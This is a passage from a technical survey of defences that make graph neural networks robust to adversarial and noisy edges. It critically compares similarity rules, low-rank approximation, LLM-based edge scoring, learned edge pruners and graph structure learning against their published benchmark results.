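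In a small example, the approximation spreads the weight of a false edge over the wrong cluster. The graph has two clusters of 16 nodes, and every node has an edge to itself and to all the others in its cluster. Two patterns describe this graph exactly. If we add one false edge between the clusters and keep the two strongest patterns, the weight of that edge falls from 1 to 0.12. But each of its end nodes also gains links of weight 0.06 to the other 15 nodes in the wrong cluster, so the total weight of its links to that cluster is still 1. A single, carefully chosen neighbour can no longer dominate, but the wrong cluster as a whole has as much influence as before. Real graphs are much sparser, and ten patterns can represent only their largest groups, so many edges outside those groups, true or false, probably lose almost all their weight.

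*GARNET* (2022), a later defence, points out that low-rank approximations produce dense matrices, which limits their use on large graphs. For ogbn-arxiv, the full matrix would have 28.7 billion entries and take up 115 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Storing only the ten patterns takes about 3.4 million numbers, but the GNN then has to multiply by the patterns instead of passing messages along edges.

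### The three rules on the same attacks

Zhang and Zitnik also compared all three rules. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on 40 target nodes under Nettack, and on the whole test set under Metattack with a budget of 20%. Both attacks took place before training.

| Attack and graph | No defence | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, Cora | 25.0% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 70.5% |
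| Nettack, Citeseer | 17.5% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 72.0% |
| Nettack, ogbn-arxiv | 23.5% | 30.5% | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Metattack, Cora | 57.8% | 68.4% | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| Metattack, Citeseer | 60.1% | 64.6% | 66.8% | 68.1% |
| Metattack, ogbn-arxiv | 41.0% | 40.9% | 41.3% | 44.4% |

Zhang and Zitnik describe GNNGuard as restoring accuracy to about its level before the attack, but on Citeseer the recovery from Nettack was only partial. The GCN had classified all 40 target nodes correctly before the attack, and accuracy on them with GNNGuard was 72.0%. This is close to the clean accuracy of 72.1%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the clean one covers the whole test set.

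On ogbn-arxiv, none of the three rules helped much against Metattack. Ignoring the edges entirely might have worked better, since Hu and colleagues' MLP reached 55.5% accuracy on the full dataset without using them. The comparison is only rough because Zhang and Zitnik used a smaller version with 31,971 papers and a different split.

GNNGuard also did well in a much larger recent test. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, tuned every model on clean data. For each run they chose 50 target nodes that the model had classified correctly, including some with many neighbours. When Nettack could change one edge per target before training, a GCN misclassified 33.5% of the targets on Cora and GNNGuard misclassified 7.5%. On Citeseer the figures were 36.4% and 6.0%. The attacks were optimised against a standard surrogate model, not against GNNGuard. An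 attacker who knows GNNGuard's rule can restrict the search to edges that pass it, and Mujkanovic and colleagues exploited this weakness in tests described later.

### Pruning by a spectral robustness score

A newer rule looks for edges that conflict with what a trained GNN has learned. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, first trains a GNN on the original graph and takes each node's representation from its last hidden layer. The next step builds a second graph by linking each node to the k nodes with the most similar representations. The method then looks for ways of giving every node a number, x, that differ a lot along edges of the input graph but little along edges of the second graph. In other words, it looks for large values of

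$$\frac{\sum_{(p,q)\,\in\,\text{input graph}} (x_p - x_q)^2}{\sum_{(p,q)\,\in\,\text{second graph}} (x_p - x_q)^2}$$

The best s solutions are eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_s$, and their ratios are the eigenvalues $\zeta_1, \dots, \zeta_s$. The score of an edge, called its Spade score, is

$$\text{Spade}(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \zeta_i \big(v_i(p) - v_i(q)\big)^2$$

An edge scores high if it joins two nodes that the GNN represents very differently. The method deletes a set share of the edges, starting with the highest-scoring, and trains a new GNN on the rest. The user has to choose k, s and the share to delete. Building the second graph takes time proportional to n log n with an approximate search, and the method also trains a GNN twice.

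Wang says in the introduction that three GNNs were tested on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, but reports results only for a GCN on Citeseer. The attack takes correctly classified test papers and links each to the paper from another class whose representation is most similar to its own. Wang adds the same edges to the original graph and to a version from which the method has removed 20% of the edges, without retraining either GCN.

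| Edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 15% or more | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The attack ran out of suitable pairs at 678 edges, about 14.9% of the total, so the results don't change at larger budgets. Wang concludes that pruning substantially improves robustness. Accuracy is steadier on the pruned graph, but pruning lowered it by 2.2 points before any attack, as much as the strongest attack did on the original graph. At attack budgets of 5% and 10%, accuracy was higher on the original graph. Under the strongest attack, it was 0.1 points higher on the pruned graph, a difference of one paper in a test set of 1,000.

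The experiment also doesn't test whether the score can find planted edges, because pruning took place on the clean graph, before the attack added its edges. A graph with 20% of its edges removed at random would have been a useful control, since a GCN trained on fewer edges may depend less on edges in general. The attack is also weak, probably because it links papers that the GCN already represents similarly, so averaging changes little. All the figures are somewhat too high, because Wang reports the best test accuracy from 200 rounds of training instead of using validation data to decide when to stop.

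### Language models that score edges

If nodes have text, a language model can read the text at both ends of an edge and assess whether the link makes sense. It can detect that two papers are related even when they use different words for the same subject, which a Jaccard score would miss. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM4RGNN, a defence based on this idea.

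Zhang and colleagues started with a clean graph of recent arXiv papers and attacked it with three methods, including Nettack and Metattack. GPT-4 then read the texts at both ends of 26,518 planted and genuine edges. For each edge, it wrote a short analysis and rated the relevance from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 6 (directly relevant). Zhang and colleagues discarded ratings that contradicted what they knew about the edge, and used the rest to train Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, to analyse and rate edges in the same way.

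On a new graph, the small model rates every edge, and LLM4RGNN deletes those with low ratings. A cut-off of 4 worked best. LLM4RGNN then adds edges, using a light classifier trained on the ratings to predict from two nodes' text embeddings whether they should be linked. Each node gets up to a fixed number of likely new neighbours. The table gives results for a GCN under Metattack with a budget of 20%. The last two graphs are samples of the full datasets.

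| Graph | Planted edges removed | Accuracy, cleaned, no attack | Accuracy, cleaned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| Citeseer | 89.1% | 74.2% | 74.1% |
| Pubmed | 56.9% | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 96.3% | 68.2% | 69.2% |
| ogbn-products | 69.5% | 79.0% | 76.6% |

Without cleaning, the attack reduced the GCN's accuracy to 34.0% on ogbn-arxiv and 57.6% on ogbn-products. The language model identified planted edges best among arXiv papers, the kind of text it was trained on. It missed 43% of the planted edges on Pubmed, yet accuracy fell by only about a point. One reason may be that classification on Pubmed depends little on the original edges. HANG-quad, a GNN architecture designed for robustness that uses no language model, also reached 84.9% accuracy on the attacked Pubmed graph.

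The added edges complicate the comparison further. On Cora, LLM4RGNN added 9,878 edges to a graph that originally had about 5,300, so most of the final graph's edges came from text similarity. Deleting edges alone gave 78.7%, and adding the new edges raised this to 81.4%. The deletions therefore matter, but an MLP trained on the same text embeddings would be a fairer baseline than a GCN that uses only word counts.

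The method is far more expensive than the older rules. Zhang and colleagues estimated that asking GPT-4 about every possible pair of nodes in Pubmed would have cost about $9.72 million, so they trained a smaller model. With 5,000 training examples, at a cost of about $47, this model already outperformed earlier defences. Training on all 26,518 examples took up to nine hours. Rating one edge takes 0.5 to 1.1 seconds. Rating the 1.17 million edges of the full ogbn-arxiv graph one at a time would take about 15 days, but parallel processing reduced the whole cleaning to about seven hours.

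An option that needs less computation is to have a language model embed each node's text once, and then delete edges between nodes with dissimilar embeddings. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested a filter of this type. In some cases, accuracy was higher on the filtered graph than on the original graph before the attack. Their data also included papers released after many of the language models they tested, because a model may have seen older benchmarks such as Cora during training. The advantage of language-model features over simple word counts did not consistently depend on this earlier exposure.

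Better features reduce the accuracy lost to an attack but do not eliminate the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that GNNs with language-model features but no edge filter lost an average of 23.1% of their accuracy under Metattack at a 20% perturbation rate on Cora and Pubmed, compared with 35.5% for a plain GCN.

### When the attacker can change the text

Zhang and colleagues tested LLM4RGNN on Cora and Citeseer with between 10% and 40% of the text randomly replaced. Accuracy varied by less than two points, but random text damage is a mild test for the same reason that random edges are.

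They also tested an attacker who has a copy of the trained scoring model and adds only edges that it rates 4 or higher. On Pubmed, with a budget of 10%, these edges lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 81.5%, whereas ordinary Metattack edges lowered it to 67.5%. Limiting the attacker to plausible edges thus removed most of the attack's effect. LLM4RGNN raised accuracy to 84.8%, mainly by adding edges.

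This attacker could choose edges but couldn't change the texts. On many platforms, an attacker can also write text. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) argues that creating new nodes, with text and links the attacker chooses, is more realistic than rewriting existing parts of a graph. For example, a spammer can't edit a well-known seller's page but can open a new shop, describe its goods in the same terms and link to that seller. The link would pass GCN-Jaccard at a threshold of 0 if the two pages shared a single word.

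Attacking text and edges together can do more damage than the sum of attacking each separately. In one test from *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), a GCN's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.2% when only the text changed, to 78.7% when only the edges changed, and to 71.3% when both did. The combined loss was 14.2 points, while the separate losses add up to 8.1. Ma, Wang and Yan also found their combined attack more effective than either type alone.

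A language model may also be easier to mislead through text than a GNN. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) reports that changes to node features that hardly affect GNNs can mislead language models that take graphs as input. Those models make predictions and don't score edges, but a language model that scores edges takes the same kind of text as input.

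### Useful edges between unlike nodes

A similarity rule deletes genuine edges even from a clean graph. *Talos* (2024) reports that 548 linked pairs in Cora, about a tenth of all edges, have a Jaccard score below 0.01. In Wu and colleagues' tests, removing such edges barely reduced the GCN's accuracy, so most of them probably carried little information or repeated what other neighbours provided.

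The loss of accuracy can be much larger on other graphs. In Zhang and Zitnik's tests, both older rules sometimes did more harm than the attack they were meant to stop. One attack on ogbn-arxiv changed only the edges of each target's neighbours and left a GAT with 63.5% accuracy on the targets. GCN-Jaccard's rule lowered this to 52.5% and the low-rank approximation to 50.5%, while GNNGuard raised it to 67.5%. Under Metattack on Cora, the Jaccard rule lowered the accuracy of GraphSAINT, a GNN that trains on sampled parts of the graph, from 65.7% to 61.7%.

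Heterophilous graphs are a harder case because the edges between unlike nodes may be the informative ones. Ngo and colleagues found that both GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard failed on such graphs. GNNGuard did have a misclassification rate of 0.00 under attack on Chameleon, but it got this score by pruning nearly all the edges, so the score is not evidence of robustness. The rate also excludes any nodes that the model misclassified before the attack. Deleting the edges could greatly reduce accuracy, since a GCN was about 20 points more accurate than an MLP on Chameleon in the earlier comparison.

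A different similarity measure can help. Zhang and Zitnik attacked an artificial graph in which a node's label is its structural position, and compared nodes by how often they occur in each position of various small subgraphs. With this measure, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy under Nettack from 38.5% to 71.5%; without an attack, accuracy was 83.4%. But the measure describes almost exactly what the model had to predict. On a real graph, someone would have to know beforehand which kind of similarity matters.

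### Missing or uninformative features

GCN-Jaccard needs node features, as *DefenseVGAE* (2020) points out. Some graphs, including the network of political blogs, have none. A common workaround gives each node a single feature that no other node has. Every pair of nodes then has a Jaccard score of 0, and the rule would delete all 19,025 edges. Wu and colleagues used this workaround when they tested attacks on the blog network, but left the network out when they tested their defence. GCN-SVD can still work on it, though it lost six points on the clean graph.

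If features exist but carry little information about the classes, a similarity rule has little basis for choosing which edges to remove, and its accuracy has the ceiling described in the previous section. Rules based on text have the same limitation when the texts are short or generic.

### Choosing the threshold on a damaged graph

Every rule has at least one setting that decides how much to cut. Published results often rely on a setting chosen for a known attack, but a user doesn't know which attack to expect or whether one has already happened. Entezari and colleagues picked r = 10 because it worked best against Nettack, and Zhang and colleagues compared cut-offs for LLM4RGNN on graphs under Metattack.

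The usual alternative is to choose the setting with the best accuracy on validation nodes. This may work if the attack affects the whole graph, because the validation nodes are then affected too and pruning improves their accuracy. It fails if the attack targets only a few nodes, because nearly all the validation nodes are clean. On Cora, for example, the low-rank approximation greatly improved accuracy on attacked nodes but lowered accuracy by six points when there was no attack, so choosing by validation accuracy would mean leaving the defence off.

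Ngo and colleagues tune on clean data to avoid fitting the settings to the attack, but this requires a graph known to be clean. No such graph exists for a protein database or social network that may have contained false edges from the start. A user can instead decide in advance on the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy, and choose the strongest pruning within that limit. With a limit of one point, GCN-Jaccard at a threshold of 0 would have passed on Cora and Citeseer, but the rank-10 approximation and Wang's 20% pruning would not.

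## Training a model to drop edges

The rules in the previous section score an edge the same way whatever the model has to predict. A learned filter trains together with the GNN, so the labels influence which edges it removes. It could in principle keep a link between dissimilar nodes when that link helps the prediction, and delete a link between similar nodes when it doesn't. But labels are scarce, and most published gains on clean graphs are small.

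### Dropping edges at random

*DropEdge* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known method of dropping edges during training. In each training round, it deletes a random share of the full graph's edges, recomputes the GCN's degree-based weights and trains on the remaining edges. It does not learn which edges to drop. The model uses every edge during validation and testing.

DropEdge targets deep GCNs, which overfit small graphs and suffer from over-smoothing. Training on a slightly different graph in each round reduces overfitting, as cropped and rotated copies of images do for image classifiers, and using a sparser graph slows over-smoothing. On Cora, DropEdge raised the accuracy of an eight-layer GCN from 78.7% to 85.8%, but raised a two-layer GCN's accuracy only from 86.1% to 86.5%. These tests used 1,208 labelled papers for training instead of the usual 140.

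DropEdge drops edges at random, so it does not separate good edges from bad ones. In the small example at the start, two false edges lowered node v's average from 0.84 to 0.31. If each edge has a 50% chance of being dropped, the average varies between −0.6 and 0.9, but its mean over all possible draws is 0.30. Rong and colleagues state more generally that random dropping leaves the expected neighbour average unchanged once the weights are normalised. The mean here is 0.30 rather than 0.31 because v's own value has more weight when neighbours are dropped.

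The variation between draws makes the model rely less on any one neighbour, which reduces overfitting. The false edges still lower the average as much as before, and they are all present at test time.

### NeuralSparse: at most k neighbours per node

NeuralSparse, which Zheng and colleagues tested on the financial graph described earlier, replaces the random choice with a learned one. Each node u may keep at most k of its edges. A small neural network with trained weights φ scores every neighbour v from the features of both nodes and any features $a_{uv}$ of the edge, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

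$$z_{uv} = \text{MLP}_\phi(x_u, x_v, a_{uv}), \qquad \pi_{uv} = \frac{\exp(z_{uv})}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} \exp(z_{uw})}$$

The next step is to draw neighbours with these probabilities. An ordinary draw would block training, because a small change in φ either leaves the chosen neighbour the same or switches it abruptly, and neither gives a usable gradient. Gumbel-Softmax sampling gets around this by adding random noise to the log probabilities and applying a second softmax:

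$$x_{uv} = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_{uv} + \varepsilon_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} \exp\big((\log \pi_{uw} + \varepsilon_w)/\tau\big)}, \qquad \varepsilon_v = -\log(-\log s_v)$$

Here each $s_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise distribution, neighbour v has the largest value of log π + ε with probability exactly $\pi_{uv}$, so taking the largest value samples a neighbour with the probabilities given by π. The softmax is a smooth approximation of this step, which lets training adjust φ. The method repeats the draw k times with fresh noise and never takes the same edge twice. The GNN then runs on the chosen edges, and training uses its errors on the labelled nodes to update both its weights and φ.

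The temperature τ controls how closely the smooth version resembles a real draw. Near zero, one neighbour gets almost all the weight, but the gradients become very noisy. At high values, the weights are more equal and the model prunes little. Zheng and colleagues therefore start high and lower the temperature during training, using τ = max(0.05, e^(−rt)) in round t. They tried values of r from 0.00001 to 0.1. With r = 0.01, τ reaches its minimum after about 300 rounds. With r = 0.00001, this would take about 300,000 rounds, so in practice τ would stay close to 1.

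For example, suppose a node has three genuine neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 1, and a false one with a score of −1. The softmax gives them probabilities of 56%, 21%, 21% and 3%. The false neighbour is chosen 8% of the time if k = 2, 18% of the time if k = 3, and always if k = 4. A node with k or fewer neighbours keeps all its edges, however low their scores.

For the small citation graphs, Zheng and colleagues set k to 5 on Cora and 3 on Citeseer, where the average node has about 3.9 and 2.8 neighbours, so a typical node loses no edges. They set k to 15 for PPI and 10 for the financial graph, where the averages are about 29 and 20, so pruning removes much more. On the financial graph, the score was highest at an intermediate k, because smaller values discarded useful edges and larger ones let more noise through.

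NeuralSparse scores every edge with the same network, so it can prune graphs it was not trained on. Unlike DropEdge, it also prunes at test time.

### How much the learned choice adds

Zheng and colleagues also ran DropEdge, which is a useful control because it drops edges at random. If it gives the same gain as NeuralSparse, the gain probably comes from regularisation. The table shows results for a GCN. Reddit is a graph of posts, and the task is to predict each post's community.

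| Graph and measure | GCN | With DropEdge | With NeuralSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, F1 | 0.922 | 0.961 | 0.966 |
| PPI, F1 | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.651 |
| Financial graph, AUC | 0.564 | 0.591 | 0.610 |
| Cora, accuracy | 0.810 | 0.828 | 0.837 |
| Citeseer, accuracy | 0.694 | 0.723 | 0.741 |

On every graph except PPI, random dropping achieved more than half of NeuralSparse's gain, from 59% on the financial graph to 89% on Reddit. On Cora, the two methods differ by 0.009, less than one standard error with ten runs each. Because random dropping also helped on the financial graph, NeuralSparse's improvement there is weaker evidence of irrelevant transactions than it first appears.

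Learning which edges to drop accounted for most of the gain only on PPI. Two older methods that remove edges from a graph once, without using labels, lowered the GCN's score on all five graphs, so having fewer edges alone does not explain the results either.

### PTDNet: a gate for every edge

A fixed k treats a node with mostly good neighbours like one with mostly bad ones. PTDNet, a method from 2021, has no such limit. It gives each edge a gate between 0 and 1 in every layer and multiplies the edge's weight by it. A small network computes a score $\alpha_{uv}$ from the current representations of the two nodes, and random noise turns the score into a gate:

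$$s_{uv} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \alpha_{uv}}{\tau}\right), \qquad z_{uv} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s_{uv}(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, γ is below 0 and ζ is above 1. The sigmoid alone never gives exactly 0. Stretching its range to run from γ to ζ, then setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, allows the gate to close completely. With τ = 1, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, for instance, an edge with a score of 0 is dropped in 8% of draws, and one with a score of −3 in 65%.

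Two penalties in the training loss encourage the model to close gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_1 \sum_{l}\sum_{(u,v)} P\big(z^{(l)}_{uv} > 0\big) + \beta_2 \sum_{l} \big\| A^{(l)} \big\|_*$$

The β₁ term is the expected number of edges in use, summed over layers. In the β₂ term, $A^{(l)}$ is the adjacency matrix after gating, and the double bars with a star denote its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Minimising this sum pushes the matrix towards low rank, as in GCN-SVD. Unlike GCN-SVD, PTDNet can only weaken existing edges, so it doesn't produce a dense matrix. It sums only the K largest singular values to save time and avoid unstable gradients.

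The graph of two 16-node clusters from the previous section shows why this penalty might help. Its singular values add up to 32. Adding one false edge between the clusters raises the sum to 33.9, so deleting that edge reduces the penalty. Deleting an edge inside a cluster of the clean graph raises the sum to 33.8, so the penalty discourages it.

The distinction is less clear in sparse graphs. If a graph's only edges connect one node to four neighbours, deleting any one of them lowers the sum from 4 to about 3.5. The measured effect was also modest. In a synthetic graph where 21.1% of edges ran between communities, the nuclear-norm penalty alone reduced this share to 18.9%, and the edge-count penalty alone reduced it to 20.6%.

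### PTDNet on clean and noisy graphs

The original tests of PTDNet used three GNNs, with 140 training labels on Cora and ten runs per setting. The figures are accuracy for Cora and F1 for PPI.

| GNN and graph | Unpruned | DropEdge | NeuralSparse | PTDNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.821 | 0.828 |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 0.792 | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.803 |
| GAT, Cora | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.844 |
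| GCN, PPI | 0.660 | 0.606 | 0.651 | 0.803 |
| GraphSAGE, PPI | 0.618 | 0.610 | 0.626 | 0.648 |
| GAT, PPI | 0.973 | 0.850 | 0.921 | 0.980 |

The GCN's gain of 0.017 on Cora is within the error bars (±0.015 without PTDNet and ±0.026 with it). If these are standard deviations over the ten runs, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors. The gain of 0.143 on PPI is far too large to be due to chance. Without the nuclear-norm penalty, the PPI score was 0.752, so the penalty accounts for about a third of the gain.

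But the GAT reached 0.973 on PPI without pruning. Replacing the GCN with a GAT improved the score more than twice as much as pruning the GCN's edges did. Adding PTDNet to the GAT raised the score by only 0.007, with an error bar of ±0.022.

NeuralSparse scored 0.651 with a GCN on PPI, slightly below the unpruned GCN's 0.660. Zheng and colleagues had published the same score with the same error bar, so it may be copied rather than newly measured. Their own unpruned GCN scored only 0.532 on PPI. The two GCN baselines differ by 0.128, almost as much as PTDNet's whole gain.

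The robustness test added between 1,000 and 20,000 random edges to Cora, which originally has 5,429. With 20,000 added, 79% of all edges are random and the share joining papers on the same topic falls to about 31%. At that level, PTDNet produced relative accuracy gains of 37% for the GCN, 13% for GraphSAGE and 16% for the GAT. The gains for GraphSAGE and the GAT may be smaller because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' and a GAT can already give a neighbour less weight.

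A relative gain can look large when the baseline accuracy is very low. If random edges had reduced the GCN's accuracy to 40%, a relative gain of 37% would raise it to only 55%. An MLP reached about 64% in tests by Zhu and colleagues, which used a different split of Cora. The PTDNet comparison did not include an MLP, so it does not show whether pruning the noisy graph was better than ignoring it.

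A further experiment tracked the gates directly on a synthetic graph with 1,018 nodes in five classes. PTDNet gave cross-class edges lower weights than same-class edges, around test nodes as well as training nodes, whereas DropEdge treated the two kinds of edge alike. The conditions were favourable, because training labels covered 60% of the nodes and the features were clearest where the most edges needed removing. By design, nodes whose features were typical of their class had more cross-class edges.

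### Sorting edges into two sets

*ES-GNN* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2022) divides each edge's weight between a relevant and an irrelevant graph instead of dropping the edge. Every node has two representations, one for each graph. The model computes a score α between −1 and 1 for each edge from both representations of its two end nodes. The edge gets the weight (1 + α)/2 in the relevant graph and (1 − α)/2 in the irrelevant one, so a score of 0.6 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The model passes messages through the two graphs separately and uses only the relevant representations for prediction.

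An extra term in the loss pulls the irrelevant representations of two linked nodes together if the model predicts different classes for them. The idea is that linked nodes usually have something in common, even if it doesn't help with the task. For example, if the task is to predict which club each student belongs to, two students in different clubs may know each other because they share a dormitory. The irrelevant representation can capture that shared information and keep it out of the prediction.

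Guo and colleagues tested robustness by adding random edges, from 20% to 100% of the original number. On Pubmed, ES-GNN removed between 73% and 83% of the added edges from the relevant graph. This figure is hard to judge because they do not report how many original edges ES-GNN also removed, and deleting 80% of all edges at random would remove about 80% of the added ones. Accuracy is better evidence. ES-GNN outperformed the other models by an average of 2% to 3% on Pubmed, Citeseer and a graph of political blogs, but was about level with them on Cora.

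On synthetic graphs, ES-GNN removed 90% of cross-class edges when 90% of all edges joined nodes of the same class, but only 42% when 10% of edges did. Accuracy was still 90% in the second case, where the cross-class edges were informative. On the hardest graph, which had 30% same-class edges, the model removed 61% of the cross-class edges and reached 62% accuracy, compared with 53% without its edge-splitting step.

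Guo and colleagues also reran NeuralSparse and got worse results than the original ones. On Cora it scored 78.5%, below the GCN's 79.7%. On Squirrel, where cross-class edges help prediction, it scored 40.0%, compared with the GCN's 55.2%. Training on labels therefore did not prevent NeuralSparse from losing useful cross-class edges.

### Later learned pruners

*ADEdgeDrop* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains an edge predictor alongside the GNN, but its training target is feature similarity, not the node labels. The predictor learns to keep an edge if the features of its two nodes are similar enough. The method is therefore closer to a learned version of a similarity rule, and it has the same weakness on heterophilous graphs. The labels still influence the predictor indirectly, because it takes the GNN's current representations as input. During training, the method also shifts the predictor's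 outputs, within a small limit, in the direction that most increases its error, so that its decisions depend less on small changes.

On eight graphs, ADEdgeDrop improved a GCN's accuracy by about 0.5 to 2.9 points. On Pubmed, it scored 78.52%, compared with 78.49% for DropMessage, which randomly drops parts of messages. ADEdgeDrop can need a lot of computing resources because its predictor runs on a second graph, where each node represents an original edge and two nodes are linked if their edges share an endpoint. A single node with 1,000 neighbours in the original graph produces about 500,000 links in the second. For ogbn-arxiv, Chen and colleagues used feature similarity to remove some edges before building the second graph.

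Some graphs have edges with different strengths. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Graph Structure Learning with Attention Denoising for Node Classification*, present a method for these called EWGSL. It multiplies each attention score in a GAT by the edge's share of the node's total edge weight. It then replaces the softmax with a function called entmax, which can give a neighbour a weight of exactly zero. At the setting that worked best, a neighbour with score e gets the weight

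$$\max\left(0, \tfrac{1}{2}e - t\right)^2$$

where t is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1, 1 and −1, as in the NeuralSparse example, the weights are 0.74, 0.13, 0.13 and 0. Pruning of this kind needs no random draws and no fixed k.

Three of the test graphs link ships that came within 1.11 kilometres of each other, and the task is to predict each ship's home county. EWGSL reached 78% to 82% accuracy on these graphs, compared with 59% to 61% for an ordinary GAT. PTDNet scored between 56% and 59%, below the GAT on all three.

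The fourth graph links films that users rated one after the other. When Wang and colleagues added 15% more edges at random, EWGSL scored only slightly higher than PTDNet (42.4% against 42.0%). Their headline improvement of 17.8% is in micro-F1, which should equal accuracy when every node has exactly one label. But they report a micro-F1 of 60.7% and an accuracy of 45.0% for EWGSL on the clean film graph, so the headline figure is hard to interpret.

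### Most edges are far from a label

A filter that learns from prediction errors can learn only from edges that affect the prediction for a labelled node. In a two-layer GCN, these are essentially the edges with an end that is labelled or next to a labelled node. With 140 labels spread at random over Cora, only about 10% of edges touch a labelled node. If both ends of an edge have four neighbours, the chance that the edge affects the prediction for any labelled node is about 35%.

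The filter has to score the remaining edges by generalising from features. It can do this because all edges share one scoring network, but the training loss doesn't measure how well it generalises. When the classes overlap, the filter also has the same limit as attention.

With so few labels, a flexible filter can also overfit the training nodes. It may delete edges that happen to push a few labelled papers towards the wrong class, even if similar edges are useful elsewhere. Validation accuracy can reveal this, but the standard Cora split has 500 validation labels, more than three times its 140 training labels. Someone with only 140 labels in total would have far fewer for choosing a filter's settings.

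### Settings that depend on the noise

The right amount of pruning depends on how noisy the graph is. In tests of PTDNet on four synthetic graphs, the best edge-count penalty β₁ rose a hundredfold as the edges got worse:

| Same-class edges | Best edge-count penalty β₁ | Best nuclear-norm penalty β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

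ES-GNN needs similarly careful tuning. Guo and colleagues ran 200 search trials per dataset and varied the search range by dataset. For the weight of the extra loss term, the range was 0 to 1 on Cora but 0.00000005 to 0.000005 on Chameleon.

Zhang and Pei (2021), in *A Comparative Study on Robust Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noises*, show what can happen without such tuning. They ran eight models with the settings in their published code, assuming the developers had already tuned them. Their "local" noise changes the edges of the nodes with the most neighbours. Their "global" noise groups nodes by structural role, then replaces edges throughout the graph. The table gives accuracy on Cora.

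| Noise and level | GCN | DropEdge | PTDNet | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local edges added, 80% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Local edges replaced, 80% | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Global edges replaced, 70% | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Global edges replaced, 80% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

When noise only added edges, PTDNet did worse than the plain GCN. When noise replaced edges, PTDNet seemed far better, but the GCN's lowest scores probably come from failed training runs. Under global noise, the GCN's accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.52 as the noise increased from 70% to 80%, which the extra noise can't explain. At 80%, where the GCN trained successfully, PTDNet's accuracy was 0.01 higher.

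GraphSAGE, which has no learned filter, outperformed PTDNet in three of the four rows, but it did poorly on Citeseer, which Zhang and Pei attribute to nodes without any edges. Neither graph shows how PTDNet would perform if its settings were tuned to each noise level, but a user who doesn't know the noise level can't tune them that way.

### Noise that ignores the filter

All these tests added edges at random, although Chen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both describe theirs as attacks. In a citation graph, a random edge usually joins papers on different topics with few words in common, so a filter that compares features should detect it relatively easily.

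The scoring networks in NeuralSparse and PTDNet are differentiable so that they can train together with the GNN. An attacker with a copy of them can use the same gradients to find harmful edges that the filter would keep. Edges planted before training also affect what the filter learns. An attacker could connect a few labelled nodes so that a certain kind of cross-class edge looks useful, then add edges of that kind to unlabelled target nodes.

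## Relearning the whole graph

Graph structure learning (GSL) learns a new or revised graph together with the GNN. A learned filter can only weaken or delete existing edges, but GSL can also add missing ones, so two papers on the same subject can exchange information even if neither cites the other. The search space is much larger than a filter's, because a graph with n nodes has about n²/2 pairs that could be linked. Cora has 3.7 million such pairs and 5,278 edges.

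### How the methods work

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Structure Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, divide graph structure learning (GSL) into three steps. The first gives every node a representation, which may be its raw features, an average over its old neighbours, or the output of an MLP or a GNN. The second builds new edges from these representations, most often by linking each node to the k nodes most similar to it. The third merges the new graph with the old one, by adding the two together or by running a GNN on each and combining the results, though a few methods use only the new graph.

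The merging step matters for robustness because a method that adds its new edges to the old ones keeps any planted edge and only dilutes its effect. Suppose a paper in Cora has four neighbours on its own topic, and an attacker links it to four papers on one other topic. Counting the paper itself, its own topic leads by five votes to four, or 0.11 of the total. If GSL then adds 20 neighbours, with 14 on the right topic and one on each of the six others, the count becomes 19 to 5 out of 29, and the lead rises to 0.48. Without an attack, the same 20 edges would have reduced the lead from 1 to 0.72.

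### Pro-GNN

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, skipped the node representations and learned the adjacency matrix directly. They had noticed that Metattack raises the rank of this matrix and tends to link nodes with different features. Their method, Pro-GNN, penalises both. It looks for a new matrix S and GNN weights θ that minimise

$$\|A-S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,S) + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X)$$

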